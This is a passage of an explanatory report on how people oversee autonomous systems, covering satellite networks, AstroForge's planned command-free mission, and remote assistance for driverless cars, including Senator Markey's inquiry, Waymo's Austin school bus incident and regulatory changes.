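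His example of communication networks is more convincing. Satellites in a broadband constellation move at about 27,000 km/h, so their links to each other and to the ground constantly break and re-form, and software has to keep rerouting data and adjusting the radio beams. As with InnoCube's wheels, a decision would be out of date before a person had read it. Halliwell expects operators to set the rules, investigate anomalies and step in when something seems wrong, which is human-on-the-loop supervision.

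AstroForge, a US company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to run its Autonomy-1 mission from separation to completion "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). People would still choose the mission and its software, so in effect they would approve the whole flight before launch and give up the chance to change their minds afterwards.

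A long signal delay does not require a ban on all commands. Even a spacecraft 20 light-minutes away can receive a new plan the same day, and it can act entirely on its own whenever a decision cannot wait. A ban is useful mainly for testing the software, and perhaps for showing that a mission can do without a control team. But it removes a way to deal with faults the designers did not expect.

AstroForge has reason to take such faults seriously. Technical problems after launch prevented its Odin spacecraft from studying an asteroid, according to The Space Review's *The new wave of asteroid mining ventures*. The company has since built another spacecraft, DeepSpace-2. According to *We Built the Spacecraft*, AstroForge's chief executive, Gialich, planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026. He expects the design to improve through testing.

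If Autonomy-1 succeeds, it will show that software can complete one mission alone, but not that ground commands are unnecessary in general, because the flight may not include a fault that only people could have fixed. If something goes wrong, AstroForge may have to choose between sending a command to save the spacecraft and keeping its record of sending none.

The opposite view is that people should always have the final say. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, argues that AI is not yet intelligent enough to guide travellers safely through the unknown. Camp (2026), in *Space tech*, draws a similar conclusion for investors. She says AI models are excellent at processing large amounts of data but struggle with unprecedented events, and that an error in space can lead to deaths or the loss of a spacecraft. She wants AI to do the heavy computing while human experts remain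 "the ultimate decision makers".

This concern is about judgement, so it applies at any distance. It is a good reason to have people review an unfamiliar repair or a change of mission when there is time and they have knowledge the software lacks, but not to have them review a wheel command every second. Camp's claim about unprecedented events is also too general. InnoCube's small network coped with wheel faults that were missing from its training, although a stuck wheel is much simpler than an emergency with a crew on board. As AI improves, operators will have to retest where human decisions still improve the outcome.

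People can also remain responsible for a decision they did not approve beforehand. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* accepts that nobody could keep up with software deciding whose data gets through in a crisis. Each choice may look like a technical setting, but together they can determine whether a hospital or a military unit stays connected. The article calls for every such system to record what it observed and how certain it was, the options it considered and their scores, and the version of the model that was running. A reviewer could then tell a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad information.

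The article also recommends that governments name, before any crisis, someone who can override the system and be accountable for its decisions. That person could not stop a decision made in milliseconds, but could reverse a setting that cuts off a hospital for hours. For this to work, the system has to alert them to the problem, and they need the authority to act without first asking someone else.

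## Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless cars also make most of their decisions without human approval, but when the software has low confidence in a decision, it can send a question to a person in an operations centre. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they organise this help. Their replies are the largest public record of people answering an AI controller's requests over a fast link.

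The companies call the arrangement remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives an industry group's definition, under which a distant person may provide information or advice while the vehicle's software does the driving and decides how to follow a suggestion safely. Aurora operates driverless trucks, and Interiano compares its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they monitor a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's agents deal with a car only when it requests help.

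### From question to answer

Motional's letter to Markey describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls in an area where passengers get in and out. The car stops, sends details of the situation to an agent in Las Vegas and proposes a plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked area. The car checks its surroundings again before it moves, and stays stopped if something is in the way. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional may send staff to the car.

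May Mobility's agents also approve plans the car proposes, but only those that might take the car outside driving behaviour the company has approved in advance. The company's system rejects expired commands. At both companies, the person and the software have to agree before the car carries out an unusual manoeuvre. This is close to strict approval, with the software making a last check.

Waymo's process is further from approval. According to Waymo's letter, a car may request advice even when its software could confidently proceed. The software stays in control while it waits, and it can reject the answer. It resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent replies. A slow reply therefore often makes no difference, whereas it would delay every action if each one needed approval.

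The questions also vary in importance. Some agents check whether a car is empty or clean, while others suggest a path around an obstacle. A more senior team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police. Only some of this work affects how the car drives, so the number of requests would be a poor measure of how much the driving depends on people.

### How often people help

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene. Waymo told Markey that the raw number of requests for assistance was not material to judging its software, because the software resolves most of them itself. That is a reason to publish both figures Markey had asked for, the number of requests and the number of answers that changed what a car did.

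Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit on how many questions its remote agents answer per ride. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 11,760 hours of work a week, or 1.8 minutes per ride. If agents were busy 70% of the time and needed 15 seconds for each answer, they could have answered about five questions per ride. The true number may be much lower, since agents have other duties and the company needs spare staff for busy periods.

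As a sign of progress, Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026. It did not publish total numbers of interactions. The total would have fallen by almost 90% if requests of other kinds had stayed constant, but the share would also have fallen if those requests had become more common.

Some companies adjust the number of cars to the number of agents. Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and can call in more of them, transfer work to another centre or put fewer robotaxis on the road. A taxi service can reduce the number of cars because customers can wait or travel some other way.

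### The delays companies reported

Markey asked how long it takes for a person to begin responding to a car's request, and how long after that response the car acts. Most of the figures he received cover only the time a message takes to travel.

| Company | Reported one-way delay | Reported worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms (median) | none given |
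| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 ms (median) | none given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | none given |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 ms | none given |
| Motional, agent to car | 80 ms | none given |
| Zoox | none given | 333 ms |
| Aurora | none given | none given |
| Tesla | none given | none given |

Motional's two figures probably differ because the car has to send pictures, while the agent sends back a short instruction. Motional's round trip takes 380 milliseconds. Doubling Waymo's median figures gives a round trip of 300 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 500 milliseconds for those in the Philippines.

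These delays are small compared with the time people need to answer. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the agent's review, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If an exchange takes ten seconds, signal delay accounts for 3% of that time with an American agent and 5% with one in the Philippines. The one-way delay from abroad is two-thirds longer, as Markey's office points out, but this adds only 0.2 seconds to the exchange.

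A better reason to question the use of overseas agents is that they need a Philippine driving licence and training in local road rules, but not a US licence. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because road rules differ between countries. Waymo could measure whether it leads to more wrong answers by giving overseas and US agents the same recorded situations.

Markey's office also cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Drivers in the steering experiment by Chen and colleagues first did clearly worse at a similar delay, 200 to 300 milliseconds. The 300-millisecond figure does not apply to a remote worker answering a question sent by a stopped car. Markey's office found no federal standard or research that identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

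A car at 50 km/h travels about 140 m during a ten-second exchange with a remote agent. Replacing an agent in the Philippines with one in the United States would shorten that distance by less than 3 m. The office's report nevertheless argues that every millisecond counts when a car suddenly needs guidance in a dangerous situation. Waymo says its cars avoid collisions themselves and that it did not design remote assistance for that purpose.

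In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. The car handled the braking, and a remote agent became involved only after it was too late for braking to help. According to the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, the agent, who was in Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

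Delay can still make an answer out of date. Zoox acknowledges that an agent may see stale information, but says its robotaxi would not follow guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk. In Waymo's example of such a check, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The check worked because the software could recognise the cyclist without help, so it is less reliable when the software has asked a person about something it cannot recognise.

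### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms. Texas law requires traffic to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed, making six in all, and there was no crash.

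The NTSB's preliminary report does not attribute the wrong answer to delay. The agent's location rules out the longer delay from the Philippines, and the usual 150 milliseconds between an American agent and a Waymo car could hardly explain the error, since the car was standing still and several vehicles had time to pass. A frozen or unclear picture could have caused it, but the report does not describe what the agent saw. Markey's office asked whether the agent had received outdated information over a slow connection and held a US licence.

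The human agent's answer made the outcome worse, because the car had already stopped correctly. A fast link did not prevent the mistake, just as it did not for the airline pilots who missed conflicts in a simulator. The answer had much the same effect as permission to pass the bus, although the question in Austin was not a request for permission. A clearer request might have shown the proposed path with the question "Can the car pass the bus now?", so that the agent had to consider the consequence of the answer as well as the lights.

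Markey's office takes the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. The criticism is fair. The software requested help because it could not determine with certainty whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer that they were not.

A safer rule would account for the harm each mistake could do. Waiting for a bus with no active signals usually wastes little time, while passing one that is loading children could kill somebody. The car could therefore stay stopped if one person answers "Yes" but require a second, independent check before acting on a "No". The extra check might take another ten seconds, which would matter little while the car is stopped beside a school bus.

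Waymo says it measures its agents on both correctness and handling time. Pressure to answer quickly could make agents less careful, though there is no evidence that it did so in Austin. Agents who make a mistake immediately lose their certification and need more training before they return to live work, which may keep them from repeating the error but does not protect the car from the first one.

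*NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, goes further than the NTSB's findings. The NTSB had established that an agent gave a wrong answer, but had not determined the probable cause. The agency's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still lists the case as ongoing. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB has since begun investigating another incident in Austin, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

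A software fault had caused similar behaviour before. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo reported that some cars stopped for a school bus and then set off while its signals were still active. Waymo finished updating the cars in November 2025, two months before the agent's wrong answer in Austin. But most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA identified happened after the update, Reuters reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out why. Some of the incidents may have involved wrong human answers and others only software, so one case is not enough to tell which is the bigger problem.

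Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's wider record in January, saying its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week (Education Week, 2026). In November, the company said it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but a driver or company can break the law without being cited.

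### Mistakes that prompt no question

Remote assistants usually see only the situations in which the car requests help. If the software misreads a road with high confidence, it doesn't request help, so the assistant has no chance to notice the danger. A person reviewing every plan might notice it.

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed motorway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when a car might be in one. It also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a construction zone.

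Slowing down gives an agent more time to help. During a ten-second exchange, a car travels about 290 m at 65 mph and about 90 m at 20 mph. But slowing down is no help if the software does not suspect that the lane is closed. The problem returned that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its motorways, and the company then stopped motorway trips nationwide.

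Requiring approval for every lane change would be impractical because traffic would change before the answer arrived. But when a road authority announces a closure in advance, staff can remove that stretch from the cars' routes before a trip begins. Waymo's July recall included changes to better identify planned construction zones. These advance checks avoid the delay, but they cannot cover a roadblock that police have just set up.

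### When the link fails

An assistant may be busy or the mobile network may fail, so the companies have to decide what a vehicle does when it gets no answer. Interiano says Aurora's safety requirements cover cases where an assistant does not respond for any reason. The truck should then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional, Nuro and Zoox also design their vehicles to reach a safe state by themselves.

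Markey's office sees these stops as a sign that the cars depend on timely human help. The cars do need help to complete some trips, but that does not mean they need it to avoid a crash. The office's stronger objection is that the plan assumes a car can find a safe place to stop without the human help it asked for. A car may follow its instructions and still be in danger if it stops in a fast lane.

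If a Waymo car has stopped in the lane next to the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can use a tool to prompt it to move a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Tesla permits more direct control. When other options have failed, its operators can steer a stranded robotaxi at up to 10 mph, starting from a standstill, after the car checks the quality of the connection. If an operator's correction comes half a second late, the car travels about 2.2 m in that time at 10 mph, or 0.45 m at 2 mph. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its link delay is, although delay matters more for remote steering than for the advice other companies give.

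### What the rules cover

In April 2026, California updated its rules for driverless vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists licence, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Companies must also report system failures and immobilised vehicles. In a background paper, the California State Assembly (2026) calls the changes the most significant since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018.

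Federal rules are less advanced. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the US government was working on requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA plans to seek public comment on how to assess the vehicles' performance and eventually aims to establish repeatable tests, according to an entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

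A limit on network delay would be easy to write and check, but it would cover only a small part of the response time and would not reduce errors in judgement. Regulators would learn more from the total time between question and answer and from the share of wrong answers. Even at 99.9% accuracy, agents who answered 100,000 questions a week would get 100 wrong. Waymo already measures correctness and handling time, so it should be able to report both to a regulator.
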